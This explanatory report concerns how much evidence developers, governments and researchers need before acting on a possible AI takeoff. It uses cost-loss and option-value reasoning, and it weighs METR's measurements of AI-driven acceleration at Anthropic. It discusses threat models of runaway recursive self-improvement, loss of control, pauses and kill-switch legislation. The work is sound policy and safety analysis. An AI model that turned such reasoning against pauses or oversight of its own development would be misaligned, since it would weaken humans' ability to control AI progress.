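# How much evidence developers, governments and researchers need before acting on a possible AI takeoff

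## The three actors and the decision each faces

An AI takeoff, often called an intelligence explosion, happens when AI systems doing AI research speed up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. At the leading AI companies, AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. Nobody has shown whether this is ordinary fast progress or the start of a takeoff, and developers, governments and researchers have to decide what to do before anyone knows.

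Suppose a company's own measurements suggest that AI is speeding up its research. Its managers must decide whether to start the next training run on schedule. A government minister who has read a summary of the measurements must decide whether to demand the full measurements, order a halt or leave the company alone. One of the company's engineers, who uses the newest model every day, must decide whether to continue the work, object to it or tell someone outside the company.

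In the autumn of 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from the models themselves. Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators added that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about it.

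### What a takeoff would be

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Other technologies have had similar loops (better chips run better chip-design software), but people still did most of the work in between. In this loop, AI systems would do a growing share of that work. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its computers. Such a developer now employs thousands.

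Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends largely on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists summarize this in a number, r, the returns to research effort. When r is below 1, the extra workforce cannot make up for the growing difficulty of the problems, and progress slows. At exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as r stays there. Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill, who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r held at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

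Those conditions are very uncertain. The estimates of r come from limited data and simplified models. Experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and a long training run can take three months or more no matter how capable the researchers or AI systems are. A few tasks that AI cannot do could also hold up all the rest. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off a takeoff, though newer systems are probably getting close.

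Recursive self-improvement, a wider term, is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. It is called "full" when humans are not involved. Anthropic and OpenAI use the term differently. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved it for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, and the company wrote, "We are not there yet." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. A minister who asked whether recursive self-improvement had begun could therefore get a no from Anthropic and a yes from OpenAI about much the same kind of work. Even if it had begun, a takeoff might not be under way, because the process slows down if r is below 1.

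At the start of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but specialists do not agree on any sign that a takeoff has begun. OpenAI measured its own progress in a way similar to METR's and found only a small increase, as Mother Jones also reported. Developers have voluntarily slowed some of their work, and Congress has not enacted any power specifically for stopping a takeoff.

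### What each actor sees and can do

Developers see the most evidence, because a takeoff would begin with internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were ones it had not released, and that three of them finished training between July and October. Even with this access, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, though he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In his statement, which ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also explained that details were redacted because publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Publishing a method can't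 be undone, unlike postponing a training run, which managers can restart a month later.

Governments depend on what companies tell them. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators companies must report. McCandlish conceded that policymakers struggle to get a sense of how fast AI is progressing. Some outsiders get more access, but this depends on company policy. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access like an employee's, which would make them embedded evaluators (independent assessors who work inside a developer).

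Unlike any single company, a government can bind every developer in its territory at once. In the United States, that power would have to come from older emergency laws written for other dangers, or from bills that have not passed. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model, including its internal use (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). One of its two sponsors was still rewriting it at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, was in committee in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, so a takeoff that started with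 an unreleased model might fall outside it. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*).

The engineer inside the company sees a small part of it up close. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, and the productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Even so, an engineer who judged the whole company's progress by her own productivity would probably overestimate it. If she is worried, she can ask for a transfer or talk to a manager, and neither step commits her to much. Resigning is harder to reverse,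 and disclosing a confidential document can't be undone once people have read it.

Academics and forecasters outside the companies work from public benchmarks and redacted reports. A person's employer does not always determine whether they have inside access. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the Anthropic investigation and did not see the unredacted report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed one of its own published thresholds, based on roughly the information any careful reader could find. Outsiders have no training run to stop and usually no secret to disclose, and they can publish a forecast and revise it the following week.

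| Actor | Steps it can end at little cost | Steps it can hardly undo | What a false alarm costs | What a missed alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Postpone a training run; limit staff use of a new model | Publish the methods behind a speed-up | Revenue, and ground lost to rivals | Control over its own systems, and harm to everyone else |
| Government | Request data; send in evaluators | Halt an industry for a long period; threaten another state | Delayed benefits, abuse of the new power, less belief in the next warning | Harm to the population, with little time left to legislate |
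| Researcher inside | Raise a concern; ask for other work | Resign; disclose confidential evidence | Job, reputation, perhaps a lawsuit | A warning that nobody else was placed to give |
| Academic or forecaster outside | Revise a forecast; start a new project | Abandon a field of work | Credibility | A public with less time to prepare |

A false alarm here means acting on signs of takeoff when none is under way, and a missed alarm means failing to act when one is. A developer bears most of the harm from its own false alarm but only part of the harm from a missed one. When METR published its findings, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* described the offering as possibly the biggest of its kind ever. A halt then would have been costly for reasons unrelated to the danger. The engineer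 would personally bear the consequences of speaking up, while everyone would benefit from a correct warning.

### Thresholds, standards of proof and triggers

People who argue about "how much evidence" is needed often mean different things by it. Suppose a tenant smells gas in the hall of her building. A faint suspicion is enough for her to open a window, which has no downside, but she needs a much stronger one to wake forty neighbours at three in the morning. The level of suspicion she needs for each action is its evidence threshold. An engineer from the gas company then wants to force the door of an empty flat. If the law allows this only when he can show reasonable grounds for thinking that life is in danger, that requirement is a standard of proof. The caretaker has instructions to close the main valve whenever the meter reads above a set level. That level is a trigger, and the caretaker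 can act on it without judging whether there is a leak.

An *evidence threshold* is the probability of takeoff at which an actor should take a given action. A *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before someone can act under a law or an institution's rules. A *trigger* is a condition, written down in advance, that starts a specific action when met.

An actor can have good reason to act without meeting the legal standard for acting. The gas engineer may be right that the door should come down and still lack the grounds the law requires. A government could be in the same position under the FRONTIER Act, which would require the Secretary of Commerce to find that a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary might think a takeoff 30% likely, and consider that ample reason for a short halt, but still be unable to make that finding.

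A different weakness of triggers is that someone must still decide whether the condition has been met. The threshold Cotra had in mind is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already met it, but Anthropic's filing for its share sale said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A condition can also be met while the danger is still small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

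### The claim that thresholds should differ

The claim under examination can now take the form of an argument.

1. Developers, governments and researchers have different information about whether a takeoff has begun.
2. They can take different actions, and some of those actions are much harder to undo than others.
3. False alarms and missed alarms cost them different amounts.
4. The probability at which an action becomes worth taking depends on what each kind of mistake would cost, on how easily the actor could undo the action, and on whether waiting would bring better evidence.
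5. Therefore developers, governments and researchers should act at different probabilities of takeoff.

The evidence needed depends on the action as much as the actor. A government that only asks for data needs less evidence than a developer that shuts down its main research programme, even though governments generally have greater powers. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that engineers always need the least evidence and governments the most.

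What an actor knows changes how probable it thinks a takeoff is, but not necessarily the probability at which it should act. Two neighbours could have the same threshold for calling the gas company, but if one has a cold, only the other may smell the leak and call. What an actor expects to learn can change the threshold itself, because it affects the value of waiting. A developer that expects a decisive experiment next week has a reason to delay anything it could not undo, while an outsider who will see nothing new for six months has much less reason to wait.

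A developer that weighs only its own losses will demand a great deal of evidence before it pauses, because most of the harm from a missed alarm would fall on other people. If it weighs everyone's losses, as a government is supposed to, both will see a missed alarm as equally terrible, and part of the difference in premise 3 disappears. But one company's mistaken month of delay still does less damage than a mistaken order that stops a whole industry, no matter whose losses are counted. The argument for different thresholds is therefore stronger when it rests on what each actor would do than when it rests on who would bear the harm.

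The strongest practical reason against high thresholds is the lack of time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a thought experiment in which the twentieth century runs ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. In a takeoff, waiting for one more quarter's data could use up most of the period in which acting would help. Chan and colleagues therefore urge policymakers to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, which leaves open how much evidence each measure should require.

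## Calculating how much evidence an action needs

An actor can work out how much evidence an action needs by comparing the loss from acting unnecessarily with the benefit of acting when it is needed. Suppose a roads manager hears that ice may form overnight. Sending out the gritting lorries costs £10,000. If she doesn't send them and the roads freeze, accidents and closures cost £80,000. If the probability of ice is q, doing nothing costs £80,000 × q on average, so gritting is cheaper whenever q is above one in eight.

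Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model and trace it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the rule that each forecast user should act when the probability of bad weather exceeds their ratio of cost to loss. Studies he cites found ratios of 12.5% for winter gritting, 3% for drying raisins and between 1% and 12% for loading fuel onto aircraft.

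Richardson also tested what happens when everyone gets the same yes-or-no forecast of rain. Users with a ratio near 30% got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those with ratios below 20% or above 60% got no value from the yes-or-no forecast. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could pick their own threshold. This favours different thresholds over one common trigger. However, a farmer makes the same choice many times and can rely on averages, while a takeoff may happen only once. For people who care about more than their long-run average, Richardson replaces money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to them. The same rule then applies, and people who dread a large loss act at lower probabilities.

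### The rule

Gritting costs the same whether or not it freezes, and the model assumes that it prevents the whole loss. Neither is likely to be true of a measure against a takeoff. Let F be the net cost of acting when no takeoff is under way, and B the net benefit of acting when one is, both compared with not acting. If p is the probability of a takeoff, acting brings an expected gain of pB − (1 − p)F. That is above zero when

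p > F / (F + B).

Doctors use the same formula. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one.

The rule is easier to combine with new evidence when written in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. An actor should act when p/(1 − p) is greater than F/B. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if a takeoff has begun than if it has not. The actor therefore needs a likelihood ratio greater than F/B divided by the prior odds.

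Signal detection theory, which engineers applied to radar and psychologists to human perception, has the same structure. A radar operator should report an aircraft when the likelihood ratio of a blip exceeds a threshold that depends on how rare aircraft are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Both are cases of Bayesian decision theory, in which people update their probabilities on the evidence and then choose the action with the highest expected value.

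### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. In this example, each actor starts with a 10% probability that a takeoff is under way (odds of 1 to 9). F and B are in arbitrary units, and only their ratio within each row matters.

| Action | F | B | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses briefly | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 0.45 |
| Researcher changes project | 1 | 4 | 20% | 2.25 |
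| Government issues an emergency order | 30 | 60 | 33% | 4.5 |
| Employee goes public | 6 | 6 | 50% | 9 |

On these numbers the developer should already pause, because 10% is above the 4.8% threshold. The likelihood ratio it needs is below 1, so the pause would still be justified if the next piece of evidence counted somewhat against a takeoff. The researcher needs an observation, such as a test result, that would occur 45% of the time in a takeoff and 20% of the time otherwise. The employee needs one that would occur 90% of the time in a takeoff and 10% of the time otherwise, and few single observations are that strong. Several weaker observations can add up if they are independent, since two with ratios of 3 multiply to 9, but a report and ten newspaper articles about it count as one observation.

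The lower the prior, the more evidence each actor needs to reach the same threshold. If the employee starts at 2% instead of 10%, she needs a ratio of 49 instead of 9, and even the developer's pause needs a ratio of about 2.5. Two people who agree on every threshold can therefore disagree about what to do because one of them thought a takeoff was less likely to begin with.

The threshold changes when the harm from acting changes. Suppose a new law protects the employee from a lawsuit, which reduces the harm from going public (F) from 6 to 2. Her threshold falls from 50% to 25%, and the ratio she needs falls from 9 to 3. The ratio is proportional to F, so cutting F by two thirds has the same effect as finding evidence three times as strong.

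Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that when doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent, they can count that outcome twice, in the probability and again in the benefit. Someone who uses "takeoff" to mean an acceleration that ends in disaster runs the same risk. If p is the probability of any sharp acceleration, B has to be an average over those that would end well and those that would not. If p covers only the disasters, discounting B for the chance of a harmless outcome would count that chance twice.

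### What reversibility changes

A mistaken action does harm only until someone reviews and reverses it, so an action that will be reviewed soon needs less evidence. Suppose that a pause and a ban would each bring a benefit of 100 if a takeoff were under way. If no takeoff were under way, the pause would do harm of 2 before managers reviewed it, and the ban would do harm of 50 before a legislature could lift it. A takeoff would then have to be at least 2% likely to justify the pause and at least 33% likely to justify the ban.

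The comparison makes the pause look slightly better than it is, because a short measure usually achieves less. If the pause brought a benefit of only 10, its threshold would be 17%. The comparison also assumes that the review will take place and that the developer can return to roughly where it was, which a rival may make impossible. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. A month's pause would use about a twelfth of that margin. Ten in a row would use most of it, and the tenth would be much harder to undo than the first.

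Under Gan's own model, delay may be less harmful than it seems, because developers keep acquiring computing power while they wait. If that power doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can follow its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. The pause still delays every new model by a year, but it does not weaken the developer.

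### Waiting for better evidence

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting, but often an actor can also wait. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) started a line of work on when waiting is worthwhile, and Claude Henry made a related argument the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows what the farmland would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. A government that waits can keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it otherwise, but one that clears it today loses that choice. The expected gain from being able to choose later is called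 quasi-option value.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that can postpone building a factory until it sees which way prices move holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it starts to build. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two theories are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, found that they differ, since quasi-option value is the value of learning once the forest has been kept, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of keeping it when learning is possible. This difference matters less for a decision about takeoff than a condition Fisher stressed, which is that postponing a decision has value only if the person deciding will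 learn something in the meantime.

Opponents of a ban can use this argument, because a ban is costly and hard to lift, and next month's measurements may show that it was unnecessary. Supporters of restraint can use it too. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, in which a company finds out what a technology does by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, in which understanding improves without further scaling. Learning by doing is risky when nobody can scale the technology back down, so restraint now preserves the option of halting later.

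Both acting and waiting may be irreversible, so option value does not determine which is better. The OECD chapter makes this point about global warming, where a government that postpones controls avoids costs it could not recover, but the warming continues. Sims and Finnoff (2016) note in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that in environmental economics the unrecoverable costs of a policy often matter more than the irreversible damage. They re-examined that result for damage that begins at a tipping point, which looks more like a takeoff than steady pollution does.

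How much evidence the government needs before issuing the emergency order in the table depends on how fast events move. Suppose an investigation would cost 1, take a month and establish with certainty whether a takeoff was under way. If one was, the month's delay would cut the benefit of the order from 60 to 45. The government should then investigate first if the probability of a takeoff is between about 2% and 64%, and order a halt at once only if it is higher. If the delay cut the benefit to 15 instead, the government should investigate first only between about 7% and 39%. In both cases, demanding data is justified at a much lower probability than ordering an immediate halt.

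*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gave doctors a similar rule. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. If it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, she treats without further tests, and in between she tests. A real investigation of a developer would be less conclusive than the one imagined here, and so less valuable, which would bring both limits closer to the original 33%.

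### Whether better information moves the threshold

The formula F/(F + B) has no term for information, so the first premise of the argument for different thresholds supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Suppose two researchers, one inside a developer and one outside, both start at a probability of 10% and would change projects at 20%. They read the same announcement that research has sped up. The insider knows how the company measured the speedup and gives the news a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises her probability to 40%. The outsider has seen only a redacted summary and gives the news a ratio of 2, which raises his to 18%. Only she changes projects, although their thresholds are the same.

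An actor who will soon learn more is an exception. In the calculation above, the government's threshold for an immediate order rose from 33% to 64% because it would have a decisive answer in a month.

Noisy evidence is a more limited exception. Suppose a company writes its threshold as a trigger, such as "progress at twice the earlier rate". If its measurements are unreliable, a reading of "twice" should move anyone's probability less than the same reading from reliable measurements would. The action still requires the same probability, so if the prior does not yet justify the action, the company should set the trigger higher. If the prior already justifies the action, as with the brief pause in the table, a low reading from unreliable measurements gives the company less reason to call it off.

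### Probabilities nobody can measure

No takeoff has happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a prior. AI risks in general are also hard to estimate. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about the risk and capability thresholds that governments and companies might adopt. Participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that even doctors have not used the threshold model widely, because its answers have typically looked implausibly different from the thresholds doctors apply in practice.

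Managers who refuse to name a probability still imply one by their decisions. A manager who accepts that a pause would do 1 unit of harm without a takeoff and 20 units of good with one, but still declines to pause, is acting as if the probability of a takeoff were below 4.8%. Writing the number down at least lets other people dispute it.

An actor also rarely needs an exact probability. Suppose a government's advisers can agree only that the probability is between 5% and 30%. On the illustrative numbers, the developer's pause is worth taking across the whole range, and neither the emergency order nor going public is worth it anywhere in the range. Only the researcher's change of project depends on the exact probability, because its threshold is 20%. The costs and benefits are uncertain too, and an actor can likewise check whether the decision changes within their plausible ranges.

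When the range includes the threshold, robust decision-making means choosing an action that does tolerably well across the whole range. One version minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the one that would have been best. The researcher's regret is 0.75 if she changes project and the true probability is 5%, and 0.5 if she stays and it is 30%, so staying is slightly safer by this test. But moving to the new project for two days a week would reduce the largest regret to 0.3, provided that the losses and gains from moving shrink in proportion.

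*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this method to the harder problem of dividing a developer's computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. It chooses the allocation rule with the smallest worst-case regret across a baseline and 12 variations, which change assumptions such as how productive safety research is and how well its results carry over to stronger models.

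However, minimising regret without limiting the range of probabilities considered would be a mistake. In the worked example, the regret is 30 for mistakenly issuing an emergency order and 60 for mistakenly failing to issue one. Someone who compared only those two figures would issue the order on the slightest suspicion. The method needs a defensible range of probabilities, and evidence narrows that range.

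Sometimes a decision requires knowing only one end of the range. Gan studies a regulator that wants to promise limits on both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to development. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The regulator can still act if it is confident that productivity is above some minimum. In Gan's scenario, that minimum must be at least 57% of the central value for any policy to work. One policy, which puts all computing power into safety research first and then repeats the original development path, requires a somewhat higher minimum. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These results, including the 75%, depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they illustrate the method and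 are not estimates of the danger. Gan also declines to convert lost services and lives into one unit, which is necessary to calculate F/(F + B).

### Stakes so large that any suspicion is enough

If a takeoff could kill everyone, B might seem almost unlimited. If B were 60 million instead of 60, the emergency order would be worth issuing at a probability of one in two million. Nearly every measure would then be justified under the formula all the time, and evidence would hardly matter.

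B is the benefit of an action if a takeoff is under way, which may be far less than what is at stake. An order that one country enforces badly might reduce the chance of catastrophe only slightly. The action may also carry its own risk of catastrophe, which counts toward F, the harm it does if no takeoff is under way. Suppose an emergency order would lower the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points if a takeoff were under way, but raise it by one point if none were, by driving research to a less careful country or by leaving a government with powers it goes on to abuse. The threshold for acting is then 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be, because its size appears in both F and B and cancels.

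Measures that carry no such danger, such as a request for data, do have thresholds near zero. That seems right, since they impose little burden and a government could reasonably take them today. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar position, using legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to argue that the worst case for AI justifies regulation without conclusive evidence. Under Sunstein's principle, governments should also choose the methods that minimise costs.

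Some economists would object to using expected values here. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites work by Martin Weitzman and by Gollier, Jullien and Treich to support aggressive precaution when uncertainty about a catastrophe is deep, because the standard calculations break down. That is a good reason to distrust any precise threshold for a drastic step, but it doesn't establish which step is the cautious one when either halting or failing to halt could end in disaster.

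### Whose costs count

Under this formula, a developer that weighs only its own losses can have a much higher threshold for acting. Suppose the developer considering a brief pause would bear only a twentieth of the harm from a takeoff. Its B falls from 20 to 1 while F stays at 1, so its threshold rises from 4.8% to 50%.

Competition can make this worse. Tan models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe ruins both. If a rival expects the other to deploy anyway, it faces the same threat of catastrophe whether it deploys now or waits, so the threat doesn't affect its choice. In the model, a larger catastrophe therefore does not make either rival more careful, and both deploy earlier than would be best for society.

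That result depends on the winner gaining so much more than the loser, and on each rival assuming the other will race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that could agree to pause work on superintelligence together, and finds that a mutual pause can be stable when losing control would harm them enough. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less harm is needed. Pausing is also rational under a wider range of conditions when countries are moderately uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence. Tan's model better fits a race already under way, while agreement is more plausible before the rivals have committed to racing.

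A developer can decide to count everyone's losses, but a government that doubts it will can change what the developer itself stands to gain or lose. A developer loses less by pausing if its rivals pause too, because nobody gains ground. If joint action cut F from 1 to 0.25, the threshold for a developer that counts only its own losses would fall from 50% to 20%. Tan proposes sharing the winner's gains and making developers liable for unsafe deployment. In the two-player model, the liability would have to equal the harm to both rivals. Tan relies on liability to deter developers from deploying unsafe systems, but no court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

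Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is for a regulator to limit how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, and to adjust the limit as evidence arrives. In their model, this gives the best worst-case guarantee even when the company gives too little weight, or none, to harm to others and the regulator doesn't know how much it gives. The regulator still has to set the limit using its own estimate of the danger and the costs to society.

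## Judging how strong the signs of acceleration are

To compare a new measurement with a threshold, decision-makers have to estimate its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the measurement would be in a takeoff than under merely fast progress. They also have to ask whether they would have expected it anyway from the signs they have already counted, since three surveys of the same enthusiastic engineers, for example, are closer to one sign than to three.

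Progress can speed up suddenly for a while without feeding on itself, as when companies buy more chips or find a new technique. AI help can have the same effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that end once AI has improved the parts of the work it is good at. For example, if a piece of software already gets half the possible performance out of a chip, AI can at most double its efficiency.

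### Code, staff surveys and AI-led research

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Figures like these would almost certainly appear in a takeoff, but they would also appear in any period when companies had good coding tools. If they were 99% probable in a takeoff and 90% probable otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 1.1, which would raise a 10% probability of a takeoff to about 11%.

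The amount of code is also a poor measure of research. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* points out that the real productivity gain is unclear. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks.

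Staff estimates of their own productivity have similar problems. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers, and roughly fourfold among Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. By October, some Anthropic staff put their gain as high as twelvefold. The trend is clearly upward, but the size of the gains is hard to interpret, and some surveys are very small. In February, Anthropic concluded that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this conclusion was based mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

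Anthropic's index of AI-led research is somewhat better evidence. It estimates how much of the company's research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The latest figure, for August 2026, is 26% (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic gave the starting point as under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues give 1% in March. A takeoff requires AI to lead research, so this share measures the mechanism more directly than the amount of code does. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company has checked the ratings. The share would also rise if Claude took on extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable.

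These figures come largely from one company, and all of them rise when its staff use Claude more, so they should not be multiplied together as if they were independent.

### The pace of progress per unit of computing power

If a developer's models improve twice as fast in a year when it also buys far more chips, the chips may account for all of the change. But if the models improve that fast while computing power grows no faster than before, the research itself has probably become more productive. This pattern is stronger evidence of a takeoff, because a takeoff driven by better software would have to produce it and ordinary progress produces it less often. The pattern also has to last, since a temporary spurt looks the same for its first few months.

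Economists track acceleration through algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of its normal growth rate that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training small models, to tenfold a year for the whole process. If efficiency normally triples each year, doubling the pace would mean ninefold growth a year, which is still within that range. Estimates of the compute used to train models released since 2024 are also uncertain, so outsiders could easily miss a doubling of the pace.

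METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to the right measurement. Using the company's own benchmark index, METR calculated that models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and METR attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research, but considered that share highly uncertain.

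METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this could happen if AI became much better at the narrow skills that speed up AI research, many of which a computer can check automatically, while broader skills improved at the old rate. METR's other worry was that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

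Taken at face value, 1.9 times the earlier pace means that a year's progress takes a little over six months. That could be an early stage of a takeoff, but it could also be a one-time gain from good AI assistants. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though the pace could accelerate further by default, according to the statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat printed. Suppose someone thinks a doubling like this is 60% probable early in a takeoff and 20% probable otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which would raise a 10% probability of a takeoff to 25%. If the next two measurements were 3 and 5 times the old pace, a one-time gain would be a much less likely explanation.

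Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. It estimated that the productivity gain from AI would have to be roughly ten times larger for overall progress to double, which implied researchers working about forty times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this estimate. Redwood guessed that working about five times as fast would be enough, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times. By October, some staff were reporting gains of up to twelvefold, and METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration. The staff reports are probably too high, but they fit Redwood's guess better than Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic's earlier finding therefore deserves little weight now.

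### Benchmarks and real research tasks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's separate measure of time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Epoch links the change to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If so, the two measures mostly recorded the same event, the introduction of a new technique. Epoch's later data, up to 1 September 2026, put growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, close to its earlier estimate of 15. Steady growth in the index is weak evidence against a takeoff, because the index leaves out models that companies have not released.

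The apparent size of an acceleration can depend heavily on when an analyst decides it began. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined a similar trend that the company had calculated for its own models. If the acceleration starts at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points, a factor of 4.28. The second figure depends on very few data points, because only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview.

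METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Chan and colleagues note that it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend held, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take people several months. But Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's horizon, which METR found to be "at least" 16 hours, was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Models with 20-hour and 200-hour horizons may therefore be hard to tell apart, which makes the measure least reliable in the range where a takeoff would show up.

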